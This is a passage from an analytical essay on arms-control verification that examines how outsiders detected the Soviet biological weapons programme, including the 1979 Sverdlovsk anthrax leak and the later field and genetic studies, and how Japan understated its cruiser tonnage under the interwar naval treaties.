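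Sources disagree about how much Gorbachev knew before May 1990. Hoffman treats his role in that period as unclear, while Smithson, drawing on Alibek among others, writes that he approved a billion-dollar expansion plan in the winter of 1987. There is no real doubt that he knew of the programme after 15 May 1990, when Zaikov sent him a letter describing it, the day after the Western protest. The letter was selective, gave a misleading picture of the programme's history, and claimed that the United States was doing the same, but it contained enough to make Gorbachev's later denials untrue. Leitenberg counts as many as fifteen approaches by American and British leaders and officials between May 1990 and July 1991, all without result. Gorbachev first promised to find out, then said that the Soviet Union had no such weapons and that he had heard the Americans did.

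Leitenberg's main explanation is that Gorbachev was politically weak. During those months he was dealing with German reunification, food shortages, the secession of the Baltic republics and the rise of Yeltsin. He had turned for support to the KGB and the army, which protected the programme. The KGB controlled the information that reached him, and the military habitually lied. Washington and London did not want to weaken him further by going public. Leitenberg offers this as the best available answer and does not claim to have proved it.

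Gorbachev had strong diplomatic reasons to end the programme and more formal power than anyone else in the country, but he did not end it. This is a serious difficulty for any agreement that depends on a leader's good faith. Yeltsin, who had less to protect, promised in 1992 to abolish the programme and dismiss the officers in charge. Those officers had advised him that January to continue the work, and they kept their posts.

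## Outside evidence of the Soviet breach: intelligence, epidemiology and inspections

People who cite the Soviet programme often say that it went undetected for almost two decades. That could mean foreign governments never noticed it, suspected it but could not prove it, or were fairly sure of it and did nothing effective. Premise 2, that the other parties will not find out in time to respond, covers all three cases, but they have different remedies. For example, more satellites would not have helped a government that already believed its analysts but did not know how to respond.

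For most of the period, American officials strongly suspected a Soviet breach but could not prove it. They depended on national intelligence means (satellites, intercepted signals, spies and defectors), which a state can use without the other's consent.

### American intelligence before 1979

In 1965 two American intelligence officers, Lexow and Hoptman, conceded in a secret article, *The Enigma of Soviet BW* (biological warfare), that there was "no firm evidence" of an offensive Soviet programme. Analysts had searched Soviet journals for signs of censorship and for medical research that public health did not seem to require, but found little.

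Their best lead was Vozrozhdeniya Island in the Aral Sea. In 1951 a former German intelligence officer named Hirsch had reported, from wartime German files, that the Soviets moved their germ trials there in 1936. High-altitude photographs taken in 1957 showed more than 150 buildings, barracks for about 1,400 people, a walled area that looked like laboratories, and tracks leading to five sites, each with a tower. The photographs at first seemed to confirm his report, but the analysts decided they could not classify the island as a germ weapons site. The apparent test grids were small and unlike American ones, the island had no proper airstrip, and people seemed to live on a smaller island directly downwind.

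In fact it was the programme's open-air test range. The analysts had photographs of it but discounted them, partly because the Americans would have built such a range differently. Lexow and Hoptman also argued that an advanced Soviet programme should have been detected by then, as the nuclear and chemical programmes had been. That inference works only if the available methods would have revealed such a programme, and they had just explained that the methods were poor. The BWC did not yet exist, so there was no breach to find, but the same reasoning could lead analysts to miss a breach of any treaty.

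The next major estimate was the CIA's *Soviet Chemical and Biological Warfare Capabilities* (1969). According to Smithson, the CIA thought the Soviet military was sceptical of germ weapons because their effects were delayed and unpredictable, and that political considerations would "weigh very heavily" against using them first. Nixon had this analysis when he renounced the weapons later that year. Smithson calls it far off the mark, which seems a little harsh. The CIA credited the Soviets with research into making germs more virulent and longer-lasting in the air, and with some ability to retaliate. It was also right about the commanders' doubts, if Domaradskij is to be believed. But Soviet attitudes in 1969 were a poor guide to what the Soviet Union would do under a treaty signed in 1972.

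### The leak at Sverdlovsk

On 2 April 1979, anthrax spores escaped from Compound 19, a military microbiology facility in Sverdlovsk, a city of 1.2 million people in the Urals. At least 66 people died. Wampler and Blanton (2001) report in *U.S. Intelligence on the Deadliest Modern Outbreak* that, according to people from the Soviet programme, maintenance staff had failed to replace a filter in a vent serving the anthrax production plant.

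Doctors identified anthrax on 11 April. Officials blamed contaminated meat, and posters warned people against buying it. Fire brigades washed buildings and trees, police shot stray dogs, and clinics vaccinated about 80% of the 59,000 people considered eligible. The KGB later confiscated the hospital records.

News reached the West in October 1979, when a Russian émigré newspaper in Frankfurt briefly reported a germ accident with thousands of deaths. The CIA had also heard from an émigré, who put the deaths at 40 to 60, but its analysts thought the evidence insufficient. After more detailed reports followed early in 1980, the Americans went back to their satellite images and intercepted signals from the previous spring. They found roadblocks and what looked like decontamination trucks around Compound 19, and learned that the Soviet defence minister had visited the city. Some of the best evidence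 had therefore been in American files for most of a year, but apparently no one had had a reason to look for it.

Smithson describes a March 1980 Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) report based on four Soviet informants. The most important was a physician who had talked to colleagues treating the victims. The symptoms the physician described did not fit anthrax caught by eating meat or through a cut.

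That month an interagency body, the Weapon and Space Systems Intelligence Committee, issued its *Intelligence Community Assessment of Disease Outbreak in Sverdlovsk*. The committee concluded that an accident at the military facility had caused the outbreak, that the quantity of germs exceeded any peaceful need, and that there was a "high probability" of an active weapons programme at the site. The State Department dissented on the last point. It accepted that the accident involved germ weapon stocks but saw inadequate evidence of current production. The Soviet Union was probably in breach on either view, because the BWC bans keeping such stocks as well as making them.

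Five years after the treaty took effect, and less than a year after the accident, the American government had reached roughly the right answer, but it had needed a lot of luck. Without a faulty filter and a northerly wind, the analysts might have had little more than the indirect signs that frustrated Lexow and Hoptman.

Moscow replied on 24 March 1980 with an article by Tass, the state news agency, headed "A Germ of Lying". It correctly said that anthrax occurred naturally in the region, but it also repeated the cover story that people had eaten infected meat. Washington proposed confidential talks between the two countries' medical and veterinary specialists. But Sverdlovsk was closed to foreigners, and the Soviets refused to let investigators in.

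### Meselson's doubts

Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist and long-standing advocate of a ban on germ weapons, reviewed the intelligence at the CIA's request and found it unconvincing. Most of the reports came second-hand from Soviet doctors. A Russian-speaking American professor living in Sverdlovsk in April 1979 had noticed nothing unusual. Other scientists pointed out that even a real leak might have come from defensive research, which the BWC allows.

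Much of the confusion came from a mistake about the incubation period of inhaled anthrax, which was thought to be two to six days. People in Sverdlovsk kept falling ill for about six weeks. American analysts supposed that the late cases came from eating meat from cattle that the cloud had also contaminated. Meselson saw no evidence of intestinal anthrax and concluded that the sources, or the people interpreting them, were unreliable. He was right that the American account was flawed, but the error was in the assumed incubation period. Experiments on monkeys in the 1950s had already shown that spores could survive in the lungs for many weeks.

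In *Discussions in Moscow Regarding Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak* (1986), Meselson describes asking the secretary general of the Pugwash Conferences, a network of scientists concerned with disarmament, to renew an earlier request that Soviet officials let him visit Sverdlovsk. He got talks in Moscow instead. Afterwards he told American officials that the Soviet story "seemed to hang together", and the State Department criticized him in a cable for not pursuing the tough questions.

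In April 1988 Soviet physicians presented their case in Washington, Baltimore and Cambridge, at meetings Meselson had arranged. They reported 96 cases of anthrax, 79 intestinal and 17 of the skin, and 64 deaths, all among the intestinal cases. Meselson called their explanation "completely plausible and consistent" with what was known about anthrax. He told a Senate hearing in 1989 that the evidence supported it, though he also wanted a thorough investigation.

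The CIA remained unconvinced. Its analysts challenged, among other claims, the Soviet explanation that most of the dead were men because the head of the household always got the largest portion of meat.

Meselson was wrong about the cause for most of a decade, and his reputation helped keep the Soviet account credible. He had relied on false figures from the government under suspicion. Any inspection system that depends on a party's own data has the same weakness. But he kept asking for access to the site, and he changed his mind once he got it.

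### The 1992 and 1993 field studies

Meselson's team worked in the city in June 1992 and August 1993. In *The Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979*, Meselson, Guillemin and colleagues (1994) tried to find where each victim had been in the days before falling ill, and whether those places formed a pattern.

Without the hospital records, the researchers had to rebuild the list of cases from other sources. The Russian government had a list of 68 dead, compiled from KGB files to pay compensation. The team visited the cemetery plot set aside for anthrax victims and found 61 of those names on grave markers. The sociologist Jeanne Guillemin directed interviews with relatives and friends of 43 of the dead, and with nine survivors or their families. The team also had several hospital lists and notes on 42 autopsies. After dropping three people whose tissue did not support the diagnosis and adding one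 unidentified man, they had 66 deaths and 11 survivors.

They knew both the home and the workplace of 66 of these 77 people. They placed most day workers at their jobs and everyone else at home, and 57 fell within a strip about four kilometres long, from Compound 19 to the southern edge of the city. Three more lived in the strip but worked elsewhere. Counting them by their homes brings the total to 60 and makes the pattern look slightly stronger, but 57 out of 66 would have been striking enough. Of the six who neither lived nor worked in the strip, three had jobs, such as driving a truck, that could have taken them through it.

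Five victims from other parts of the city were military reservists who had attended daytime classes at Compound 32, an army base next to Compound 19, during the first week of April. A diary confirmed that the classes began on Monday 2 April. The first recorded illness began on 4 April, so the exposure must have happened between those dates.

The team then obtained weather readings taken every three hours at the city's airport. During that period, the wind blew along the strip only on 2 April, when it held steady from four in the morning until seven in the evening. For the rest of the month, fewer than 2% of readings showed wind from that direction.

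Anthrax deaths among sheep and cattle that April extended the line to six villages south of the city, up to 50 kilometres away. In Abramovo, the farthest village, the first two confirmed deaths were on 5 April. Contaminated meat could hardly explain why the deaths lay along the wind direction of a single day.

The autopsies ruled out contaminated meat as the cause more directly. Russian pathologists had kept notes and tissue from 1979, and the damage between the lungs was characteristic of inhaled anthrax. *New Evidence on the 1979 Soviet Anthrax Epidemic* (Meselson, 1993) publicised their findings the year before the full study appeared.

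No victim was younger than 24. Meselson and colleagues could not explain why, though they suggested that older people may be more susceptible. A Russian official had objected that a leak from Compound 19 should have struck hardest close to the compound. Meselson and colleagues replied that a cloud widens as it travels, exposing more people to a lower dose. Between 0.3 and 3 kilometres downwind, the dose along the centre line falls by a factor of 40, but the total dose across the cloud's width falls by a factor of only four.

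The study proved where the spores came from but did not show what Compound 19 was doing with them, which Meselson and colleagues wrote "remains to be learned".

### How much escaped

The size of the leak mattered because a few grams might have come from lawful defensive research, while several kilograms would point to a weapons plant. Meselson and colleagues estimated the size using data from a pipe workshop 2.8 kilometres downwind, where about 2% of the roughly 450 daytime workers caught anthrax. They estimated how many spores would kill 2% of people, then how large a release would deliver that dose.

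The low estimate of the release is based on the assumptions that 8,000 spores would kill half of those exposed and that susceptibility varied widely between people, as it had in a large experiment on monkeys. On a log-normal curve with a slope of 0.7 probits per tenfold change in dose, 2% mortality lies 2.05 standard deviations below the median. Dividing 2.05 by 0.7 puts the corresponding dose 2.9 powers of ten below 8,000, at about nine spores. A person doing light work in the pipe shop would have inhaled roughly two billionths of the spores released, so a dose of nine implies a release of about four billion spores, weighing a few milligrams.

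The high estimate assumed that a dose of 45,000 spores kills half the people exposed to it, that everyone is equally susceptible, and that each spore acts independently. Under these assumptions, a 2% death rate requires a dose of about 1,300 spores, and the estimated release is nearly a gram, 150 times the low estimate.

William Patrick, who had worked in the American programme for more than thirty years, said that he and other American weapons experts "hooted" at these figures. The Defense Intelligence Agency's *Soviet Biological Warfare Threat* (1986) had put the release at up to 10 kilograms. Smithson gives about 100 grams and cites both Alibek's book and Meselson's paper, although the highest estimate in Meselson's paper is just under one gram.

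These figures differ by a factor of more than a million, mostly because nobody knows how dangerous very small doses are to people. The dispute was also less decisive than either side made it sound, because a faulty vent releases only part of what a building contains, and even a gram could have come from a plant handling tons. The intelligence committee's argument from quantity was therefore weak, although its conclusion was correct.

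### Genetic evidence

Biologists have since recovered anthrax DNA from the preserved tissue. Early tests seemed to show several strains. In a 1998 interview, Valentin Yevstigneyev, a Russian general responsible for biological defence, cited these results to argue that a single accident could not have released four strains. He said his computer analysis pointed to sabotage intended to discredit the institute. He also said that nobody on the base had fallen ill, but the government's compensation list includes five residents of Compound 19.

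Okinaka, Henrie and colleagues (2008), in *Single Nucleotide Polymorphism Typing of Bacillus anthracis from Sverdlovsk Tissue*, found that one anthrax strain dominated the tissue samples. They identified a rare mutation in one sample and looked for it in twelve others. The seven that gave a usable result all had the mutation, with no sign of the common variant.

Sahl, Pearson and colleagues (2016), in *A Bacillus anthracis Genome Sequence from the Sverdlovsk 1979 Autopsy Specimens*, sequenced DNA from two victims. Only about 1.2% of it came from the anthrax bacterium and most of the rest was human, but that was enough to cover 99% of a reference genome. Compared with 193 other strains, the Sverdlovsk strain was closest to two used in Asian live vaccines. The researchers found no mixture of strains in the two specimens, no inserted genes, and none of the mutations they would expect in a strain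 bred to resist antibiotics.

Sahl and colleagues worked from an incomplete genome, so they could have missed something. Their result fits Leitenberg's account of an arsenal still made up of older, unmodified agents. The result cannot show whether the anthrax was meant for weapons, because a natural strain could be used in either a bomb or a vaccine test. Even with a perfect genome sequence, inspectors would have needed to ask why the compound was producing so much anthrax.

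### Public accusations and yellow rain

The Reagan administration made Sverdlovsk part of its public case that Moscow was violating the BWC. The other main charge concerned "yellow rain", a supposed poison made from fungal toxins. Washington said the Soviet Union had supplied it to allied forces in Laos and Kampuchea (now Cambodia). In February 1982 American intelligence called this the best hypothesis that fitted all the evidence. A later CIA estimate treated it as an established violation, determined "at the highest levels of the US Government".

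Scientists, including Meselson, discredited the charge by showing that the yellow samples were bee droppings full of pollen. This considerably damaged the credibility of the accusation about Sverdlovsk, which was true. Both accusations came from the same agencies, often in the same documents, and outsiders could not see the secret evidence that might have let them judge each one separately.

The CIA's *Soviet Program for Development of New BCW Agents* (1985) described a Soviet effort to apply genetic engineering to biological and chemical weapons. According to the report, classified institutes would keep small seed cultures, and civilian factories could switch to producing them within days or weeks. Pasechnik and Alibek later gave a similar account, including the reserve plants. The CIA analysts admitted they could not firmly tie the research to observed weapons tests. But they also wrote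 that yellow rain had "already demonstrated" how hard it was to document the use of such agents.

The DIA's public booklet of 1986 likewise began with the Southeast Asian charge. It said that a pressurised system had probably exploded at Sverdlovsk and that there may have been 1,000 or more cases. The CIA's first émigré source had reported 40 to 60 deaths, which was much nearer the truth. The booklet also described heavy military involvement in the clean-up, whereas Meselson and colleagues found that soldiers took little part in the medical response. Doug MacEachin, a CIA arms control official, later said of the decade's estimates, "They went beyond the evidence too many times."

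The intelligence agencies were right that the Soviet Union was cheating, but they got a fair amount else wrong. A government that wants its allies or the public to act on secret intelligence probably needs a better record, because a rival can use one false charge to discredit the rest.

### From Pasechnik to Yeltsin

Smithson reports that before Pasechnik arrived in Britain in October 1989, British and American officials had generally assumed that a state with nuclear weapons would not bother with biological ones. His arrival changed what both governments believed. Pasechnik described an organisation that American intelligence had known only in outline. The two governments then protested in private, without result.

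American officials did not always make good use of what defectors told them. Alibek recalled that his first debriefers in 1992 cared more about counting equipment than about the new agents he described. An American army scientist dismissed his account of germs engineered to defeat known medicines as "sheer fantasy". Officials took him seriously only after a veteran of the old American weapons programme joined the sessions. Sergei Popov, another Biopreparat scientist, said that intelligence officers did not debrief him until eight years after he reached the United States. The United States had given up biological weapons in 1969 and had few people left who knew what questions to ask.

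Yeltsin provided the public proof. He had been the Communist Party chief in Sverdlovsk in 1979 and believed that the military and the KGB had lied to him. Early in 1992 he conceded that the Soviet Union had violated the BWC, and in February he told President George H. W. Bush that the Americans had been right about Sverdlovsk. In an interview published that April he said "We are still deceiving you, Mr. Bush", and described experts who had tried to hide the remaining work from him. In May he said the KGB had admitted that military work caused the outbreak. In September a deputy foreign minister said the offensive programme had run from 1946 until March 1992.

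Yeltsin also said that after the accident the KGB chairman had asked the defence minister to scrap the plant, but that the laboratories moved to another region instead. Wampler and Blanton say that Moscow built up production at Stepnogorsk to replace what it lost at Sverdlovsk. The one event that exposed the programme to foreigners thus led the Soviet leadership to relocate part of it. No foreign government had a witness who could explain where it went until about ten years later.

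Russian officials did not consistently uphold Yeltsin's admission. In 1992 Russia declared under the BWC that the Soviet programme had never achieved anything of military significance, and Russian diplomats returned to blaming contaminated meat for the anthrax outbreak. The chairman of Yeltsin's own disarmament committee doubted that the leak had come from the military site.

### The trilateral visits

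Visits to suspect sites began before the Soviet Union collapsed. According to Smithson, the Politburo agreed to admit British and American experts, but only to facilities that staff had stripped of evidence, and Gorbachev directed weapons work to resume after the visitors left. Staff memorised cover stories. The experts visited seven Biopreparat and related sites in 1991, 1993 and 1994.

The preparations did not work very well. The visitors found chambers for testing germ clouds (some built to withstand explosions), unusual milling machines, buildings protected by earth banks, and far stricter containment than the work their hosts described would need. Staff told them about research on smallpox. The visitors concluded that their hosts were misrepresenting the work on plague. This is fairly good evidence that experts on the ground can recognise a disguised weapons laboratory. But Pasechnik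 had already told the visitors what to look for, and a team without such a source might have accepted more of the explanations.

In September 1992 Russia, Britain and the United States agreed on further visits, first to non-military sites and then to military ones. The process broke down over Russia's demand for comparable access in the West, including to commercial drug plants, and the three governments never agreed on terms for visiting military laboratories. No outside inspector has entered the Russian defence ministry's core biological facilities, which were the most important sites to inspect because they included Compound 19.

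Britain and the United States could have pressed harder, and Smithson criticises them for not doing so. Washington mainly offered money. Its Cooperative Threat Reduction programme, which helped former Soviet states dispose of their weapons, demolished the plant at Stepnogorsk and paid to convert other institutes to civilian research. This may have improved security more than sanctions would have, but it was hardly a penalty that would deter future cheating.

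### Russian compliance today

The U.S. State Department (2025) still examines Russia's compliance with the BWC individually, as it does for China, North Korea and Iran. Ford (2020), in *Russian Arms Control Compliance*, draws on the department's annual reports to review 35 years of American findings about Moscow. The department's 2020 report repeated the concern that Russia had kept an offensive programme. In 2025, according to Smithson, the department concluded that Russia was "extensively modernizing" facilities inherited from the Soviet programme, including a military institute at Sergiev Posad that had studied smallpox and Ebola. Russia has said every year since 1992 that it has nothing new to declare.

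New buildings do not prove a weapons programme, since Russia is entitled to defend itself against disease. The Washington Times (2025) reported that the department had warned about Russian research that raises concerns, which is a weaker charge than possessing weapons. Visiting the buildings would be the obvious way to learn their purpose, but the BWC provides no right to do so.

In August 2026 Ukrainian military intelligence made the more specific allegation that Vladimir Putin had ordered a secret biological laboratory built on an island in the Tver region, north-west of Moscow (Mukhina, *Intelligence*, 2026). A week later, a spokesman for the agency said only that the complex "may" be doing research related to biological weapons (The New Voice of Ukraine, *HUR*, 2026). Ukraine is at war with Russia and has an obvious interest in making the accusation.

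Journalists' reporting supports part of this claim. RFE/RL's *A Secluded Russian Island May Hold Bioweapons Secrets* connects the closed facility to an institute accused of developing biological weapons for the Russian military. The Russian version, Radio Svoboda's *Биологи в военной форме. Кто изучает вирусы на секретном острове*, identifies the facility as a Centre for Experimental Physiology, built between 2021 and 2025 and headed by a military man. However, a defensive laboratory might also have a military director and a remote site. The evidence is not much better than what American analysts had on Vozrozhdeniya Island in 1957, which they were wrong to dismiss.

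### From suspicion to consequence

The Soviet case only partly supports premise 2. American officials had strong evidence of a breach five years after the BWC took effect. They had a witness after fourteen years and a public admission after almost seventeen. The evidence alone never made Moscow stop, and the programme shrank only when the Soviet state collapsed and its money ran out. Better verification might have produced proof a decade earlier, but it is unclear how the other parties would have responded.

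| Date | What outsiders had | Strength | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1957–1965 | Photographs of Vozrozhdeniya Island | Suspicion, later discounted | None; no ban yet existed |
| October 1979 | Émigré reports of deaths at Sverdlovsk | Suspicion | Analysts re-examined old images and intercepts |
| March 1980 | Intelligence committee finding of a "high probability" | Strong evidence | Questions to Moscow, which blamed meat |
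| 1982–1986 | Reports of genetic engineering and reserve plants, mixed with yellow rain | Strong evidence, poorly believed | Public accusations; the programme continued |
| October 1989 | Pasechnik's testimony | Near proof, held in private | Joint protest in May 1990; visits from 1991 |
| 1992 | Yeltsin's admission and Alibek's testimony | Public proof of the breach | Formal ban, budget cuts and Western aid |
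| 1992–1994 | Field studies at Sverdlovsk | Proof of the leak's source | No penalty; Russian officials kept denying it |
| 1993–1994 | Further visits to non-military sites | Strong evidence of past weapons work | Visits ended without access to military sites |
| 2025–2026 | American compliance findings and reports of an island laboratory | Suspicion | Public accusations; no inspection |

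## Ship records and the Japanese case

Japanese shipyards recorded what their vessels weighed, so historians can check Japan's declarations against those figures. Nobody can yet do the same for most of the Soviet programme. While the naval limits applied, Japan built overweight cruisers and designed other ships to exploit gaps in the rules. It then gave notice, left the treaties, and secretly built enormous battleships once nothing forbade them. Only the cruisers breached an agreement in force, although critics of arms control tend to treat all of Japan's conduct as one long act of cheating.

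### The overweight cruisers

The trouble began with the four ships of the Myoko class, built in the late 1920s. According to a history of the class on the website Weapons and Warfare, the design approved in August 1923 came to exactly 10,000 tons, the most the Washington Treaty allowed for a cruiser. The navy's Torpedo Branch then persuaded the Naval General Staff to restore the torpedo tubes, which the designer had removed because he thought they endangered the ship. The staff also added anti-aircraft guns and, later, more living space. It calculated that the changes would add 500 metric tons, so it knew the ships would break the treaty.

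The finished Myōkō-class cruisers were heavier still. On trial, with part of its fuel aboard, the *Nachi* displaced 13,338 metric tons, against 11,850 in the original design. The staff had planned only 500 of the extra 1,488 tons, so about two-thirds of the growth came from bad estimating. By the treaty's measure, the ship displaced about 11,250 tons, though Military Wiki's *Myōkō class cruiser* gives 11,633. Japan reported the class as compliant.

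The Takao class, completed in 1932, was similar. Rikukaigun's *Takao class heavy cruisers* repeats the official standard displacement of 9,850 tons, while Navypedia's *TAKAO heavy cruisers (1932)* puts it at 11,350. Rikukaigun also lists a trial displacement of 12,781 tons and a fuel capacity of 2,570 tons, which suggest that Navypedia is closer. Japanese trials normally assumed two-thirds of the fuel, or about 1,700 tons. Subtracting that fuel and the official displacement from the trial figure leaves around a thousand tons unexplained.

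The Mogami class violated the limits in a different way. By 1930 Japan had used up its allowance of cruisers with 8-inch (203 mm) guns. Navypedia's *MOGAMI light / heavy cruisers* reports that it still had 50,955 tons available until the end of 1936 for cruisers with guns of up to 155 mm. The staff divided this into four ships of 8,500 tons and two of 8,450, which used almost the entire allowance. The staff then asked for fifteen guns, a speed of 37 knots and armour comparable to that of the bigger cruisers. No design could fit all of this into 8,500 tons, and by 1931 the ship had reached 9,500 tons on paper, even with a welded hull to save weight.

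The London treaty of 1930, as NavWeaps reproduces it, required each government to report a ship's standard displacement within a month of laying the keel and again within a month of completion. Japan's reports were false. A 9,500-ton cruiser was legal, but Japan's total tonnage allowance would have covered only five of them, and the false reports made room for a sixth.

This slightly weakens a common defence of the treaties. Jon T. Hoffman, a Marine officer who taught history at the US Naval Academy (not the Hoffman who published the Kataev papers), accepts that Japan understated the weight of its new cruisers by as much as 3,000 tons, but argues that this did not increase the number of vessels the treaty allowed. That is true of the heavy cruisers, because the 1930 treaty also capped their number, but not of the Mogamis, because the only limit on the size of that fleet was its total weight.

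### How much the cheating amounted to

Two ships of the Mogami class, the *Suzuya* and the *Kumano*, each weighed 11,200 tons after the navy strengthened them, 2,700 tons (32%) more than the declared 8,500. That is a large violation for a single ship, but it was 1.3% of Japan's whole cruiser allowance under the 1930 treaty, which SlashGear's *The Design Flaw That Sank A Torpedo Boat* gives as 208,850 tons. For four such ships, the excess would be 10,800 tons, or 5.2% of the allowance.

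Even this overstates the breach. The yards did not finish the *Suzuya* and *Kumano* until October 1937, ten months after the limits lapsed. Only the *Mogami* and *Mikuma* entered service in the summer of 1935, while Japan was still bound. The 9,500-ton design better indicates their weight at the time, although Japanese cruisers usually came out heavier than designed.

| Class | Entered service | Declared (tons) | Probable (tons) | Excess over declared |
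|---|---|---|---|---|
| Myoko | Late 1920s | 10,000 | 11,250 | 12.5% |
| Takao | 1932 | 9,850 | 11,350 | 15% |
| Mogami, 1931 design | 1935 | 8,500 | 9,500 | 12% |
| Mogami, strengthened | 1937 | 8,500 | 11,200 | 32% |

The three classes had four ships each. The hidden weight of all twelve ships comes to about 15,000 tons, or 7% of Japan's cruiser allowance, if the Mogamis are counted at their 1931 design weight. It comes to nearly 22,000 tons, or 10%, if they are counted at their weight after strengthening.

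Japan's official allowance was 65% of the American allowance of 323,500 tons. The hidden tonnage raised the ratio to somewhere between 69% and 71%, and Japan's admirals had demanded 70% for years. The match is probably a coincidence, given how much of the weight was accidental. Even so, modest cheating on each ship can shift a ratio that two governments have spent months negotiating.

Tonnage is also a poor measure of what Japan gained. Jon Hoffman finds no sign that the extra weight decided any battle. He attributes Japan's early night victories around Guadalcanal to better tactics, training and weapons, none of which depended on ship size. The four Myokos did well in the Java Sea in 1942, but mainly because of their torpedoes. The torpedo tubes were part of the illegal weight, so the excess may have mattered slightly more than Hoffman suggests.

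### Why the excess was hard to see

Governments had to declare a ship's draught, the depth of hull below the waterline, and a heavier ship floats deeper. Japan's Myoko-class cruisers sat almost four feet deeper than their designers intended, which a naval attaché on a quayside might in principle have noticed.

Fuel hid the excess weight, because standard displacement excludes the fuel that warships carry at sea. A Mogami carried more than 2,200 tons of oil, well over twice the excess in the 1931 design. An observer who saw the ship low in the water could not tell whether illegal steel or full tanks were the cause. To work out the standard displacement, a foreign government would have needed the ship's plans, or a chance to measure it in dock and check what was aboard.

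American naval intelligence still had poor figures for Japanese cruisers ten months into the Pacific war. In October 1942, Division of Naval Intelligence's *Mogami Class* (1942) listed 8,500 tons as official and 14,000 as an estimate. Navypedia puts the ships at 12,000 to 12,400 tons by that time, so the estimate was too high. In the same series, Division of Naval Intelligence's *Atago Class* (1942) printed Japan's declared 9,850 tons for the Takao class, and Division of Naval Intelligence's *Nachi Class* printed the declared 10,000 for the Myokos. These were recognition sheets for sailors and airmen, and analysts elsewhere in the navy may have known more. Still, the evidence supports premise 2 (that other parties will not find out in time) better than the Soviet case does, because Washington had suspected Moscow for years but seems to have taken most of Japan's cruiser weights on trust.

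### The *Tomozuru* and the Fourth Fleet

Japanese designers ran into trouble by trying to put too much on each hull, sometimes without breaking any rule. Japan wanted some 1,000-ton destroyers but had no tonnage left for them, so it ordered torpedo boats small enough for the 1930 treaty's 600-ton exemption and asked for nearly the same weapons. According to *Capsize of torpedo boat Tomozuru*, a Japanese engineering case study in the Failure Knowledge Database, the first boat, the *Chidori*, was 30 tons heavier than planned after launching, and its centre of gravity was 30 centimetres too high. On trial in 1933 it heeled more than 30 degrees in a gentle turn at 28 knots. The shipyard added bulges to the sides, the boat passed a second test, and the navy continued the programme.

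The *Tomozuru*, a sister ship, joined the fleet in late February 1934. On 12 March it capsized in rough weather near Sasebo, and 100 of the crew died. It was carrying a full load of torpedoes but little fuel or water low in the hull. Navy officers had assumed their ships could not capsize. After the accident, the navy redesigned every vessel under construction and drew up a plan to remodel each existing one, finishing the work in 1935.

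That September a typhoon struck the Fourth Fleet on manoeuvres in the Pacific. According to the Failure Knowledge Database's *The 4th Fleet incident*, waves broke the bows off two large destroyers, the *Hatsuyuki* and *Yugiri*, and damaged every other ship to some degree. In July an officer had found wrinkled plating on a destroyer of the same type and advised the navy to reconsider sending the class on the manoeuvres. A superior overruled him to avoid embarrassment. After the storm the authorities concealed what had happened. A report from Tokyo in the Auckland Star's *Fierce Typhoon* (1935) attributed the naval deaths to a collision between four destroyers and an aircraft carrier.

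The storm also damaged the new *Mogami* and *Mikuma*. The *Mogami*'s welded hull had already bent during trials in light seas. Engineers replaced much of the welding with rivets, strengthened the frames and added large bulges, which slowed the ships by two knots. A strengthened *Mogami* exceeded its declared weight by 2,700 tons, of which 1,700 were added after the 1931 design, much of it in repairs. Japan had built the ships too light because it was trying to limit how far they exceeded their declared weight. The fleet-wide strengthening lasted until the end of 1938, so yards were still rebuilding existing ships during the first two years in which no treaty limited what Japan could build.

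The case studies attribute both disasters partly to the treaties, which pushed Japan's navy to get more fighting power out of each ton. This is convincing for the *Tomozuru* but less so for the two destroyers, which had been in service for about seven years and so predated the 1930 treaty. The Washington Treaty did not limit destroyer numbers. The navy overloaded those hulls because it expected to fight a larger fleet, and it might well have done the same without any treaty.

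### Convertible ships and the Pacific islands

Each Mogami-class cruiser had five turrets with three 155 mm guns apiece. The naval staff specified from the outset that yards should be able to swap these quickly for turrets with two 203 mm guns. The yards made the change on all four ships in 1939 and 1940, in about fifteen months, when no limit applied any longer. Preparing for it had also been lawful, since the treaty restricted the guns a ship carried, not those it might carry later.

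Japan did much the same with aircraft carriers. In the early 1930s it built a submarine tender, the *Taigei*, with conversion in mind, and later turned it into a carrier. Two better-known carriers began as passenger liners. Another Weapons and Warfare article says that the government subsidised the NYK shipping line to build two 24-knot liners with stronger decks, more height between decks, and more wiring than passengers could need. Both were laid down in early 1939, when the naval treaties no longer bound Japan, so they are not an example of treaty evasion. But they show that an inspector would have had to look for features that the civilian purpose did not explain, as with the Soviet reserve plants.

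A more serious allegation is that Japan fortified the islands it had taken from Germany and governed under a League of Nations mandate, which forbade fortification. Japan discouraged foreign visitors, and many Americans suspected secret bases. The evidence for fortification during the treaty years is weak, so the allegation should not carry much weight in an argument about cheating. Harbours and airstrips have civilian uses, and the defences that American troops met there during the war are little evidence of what existed in 1936. Costlow (2022), in *Five Arms Control Lessons for the 100th Anniversary*, criticises the treaty system on several grounds but does not include this charge, and Jon Hoffman does not mention it among Japan's violations.

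### Open withdrawal and secret battleships

Japan gave notice in December 1934 that it would leave the Washington Naval Treaty. Its delegates went to the second London conference a year later to ask for parity with the United States and Britain, and walked out on 15 January 1936 when they did not get it.

The decision followed a long struggle inside Japan. The U.S. Naval Institute article traces it to Admiral Kato Kanji, who had opposed the Washington ratio from the day Japan accepted it. In 1930 Prime Minister Hamaguchi needed the emperor's help to get the London treaty approved. An assailant shot Hamaguchi six weeks later, and he eventually died of the wound. Kato's faction then drove the treaty's supporters out of influential posts. Jon Hoffman reports that in 1930 and 1931, while a liberal government was still enforcing compliance, Japanese naval building fell to its lowest level since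 the First World War. Premise 1, that a rival will cheat or leave once it benefits from doing so, therefore leaves out an important factor, because the main change between 1930 and 1934 was in who controlled the Japanese navy.

The battleship *Yamato*, the most famous supposed violation, did not break the treaties. Designers began work in 1934, which was legal, and the navy did not lay the keel until 1937, when the treaties no longer applied. Jon Hoffman makes this point correctly, but he gives the ship's size as 72,000 tons, or twice the old limit. That figure includes fuel, and the standard displacement was nearer 64,000. He also wrongly writes that neither the *Yamato* nor its sister ever fired on an Allied warship. The *Yamato* fired on American escort carriers off Samar in October 1944.

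Japan did hide the ships, but it was entitled to. A New Zealand newspaper of March 1938, preserved in Papers Past, explained that Japan belonged to neither the League nor the 1936 treaty and so had no duty to give any foreign power information about its armaments. This secrecy is a real drawback of letting a treaty lapse, since Tokyo previously had to declare at least its ships' weight and draught to the other parties.

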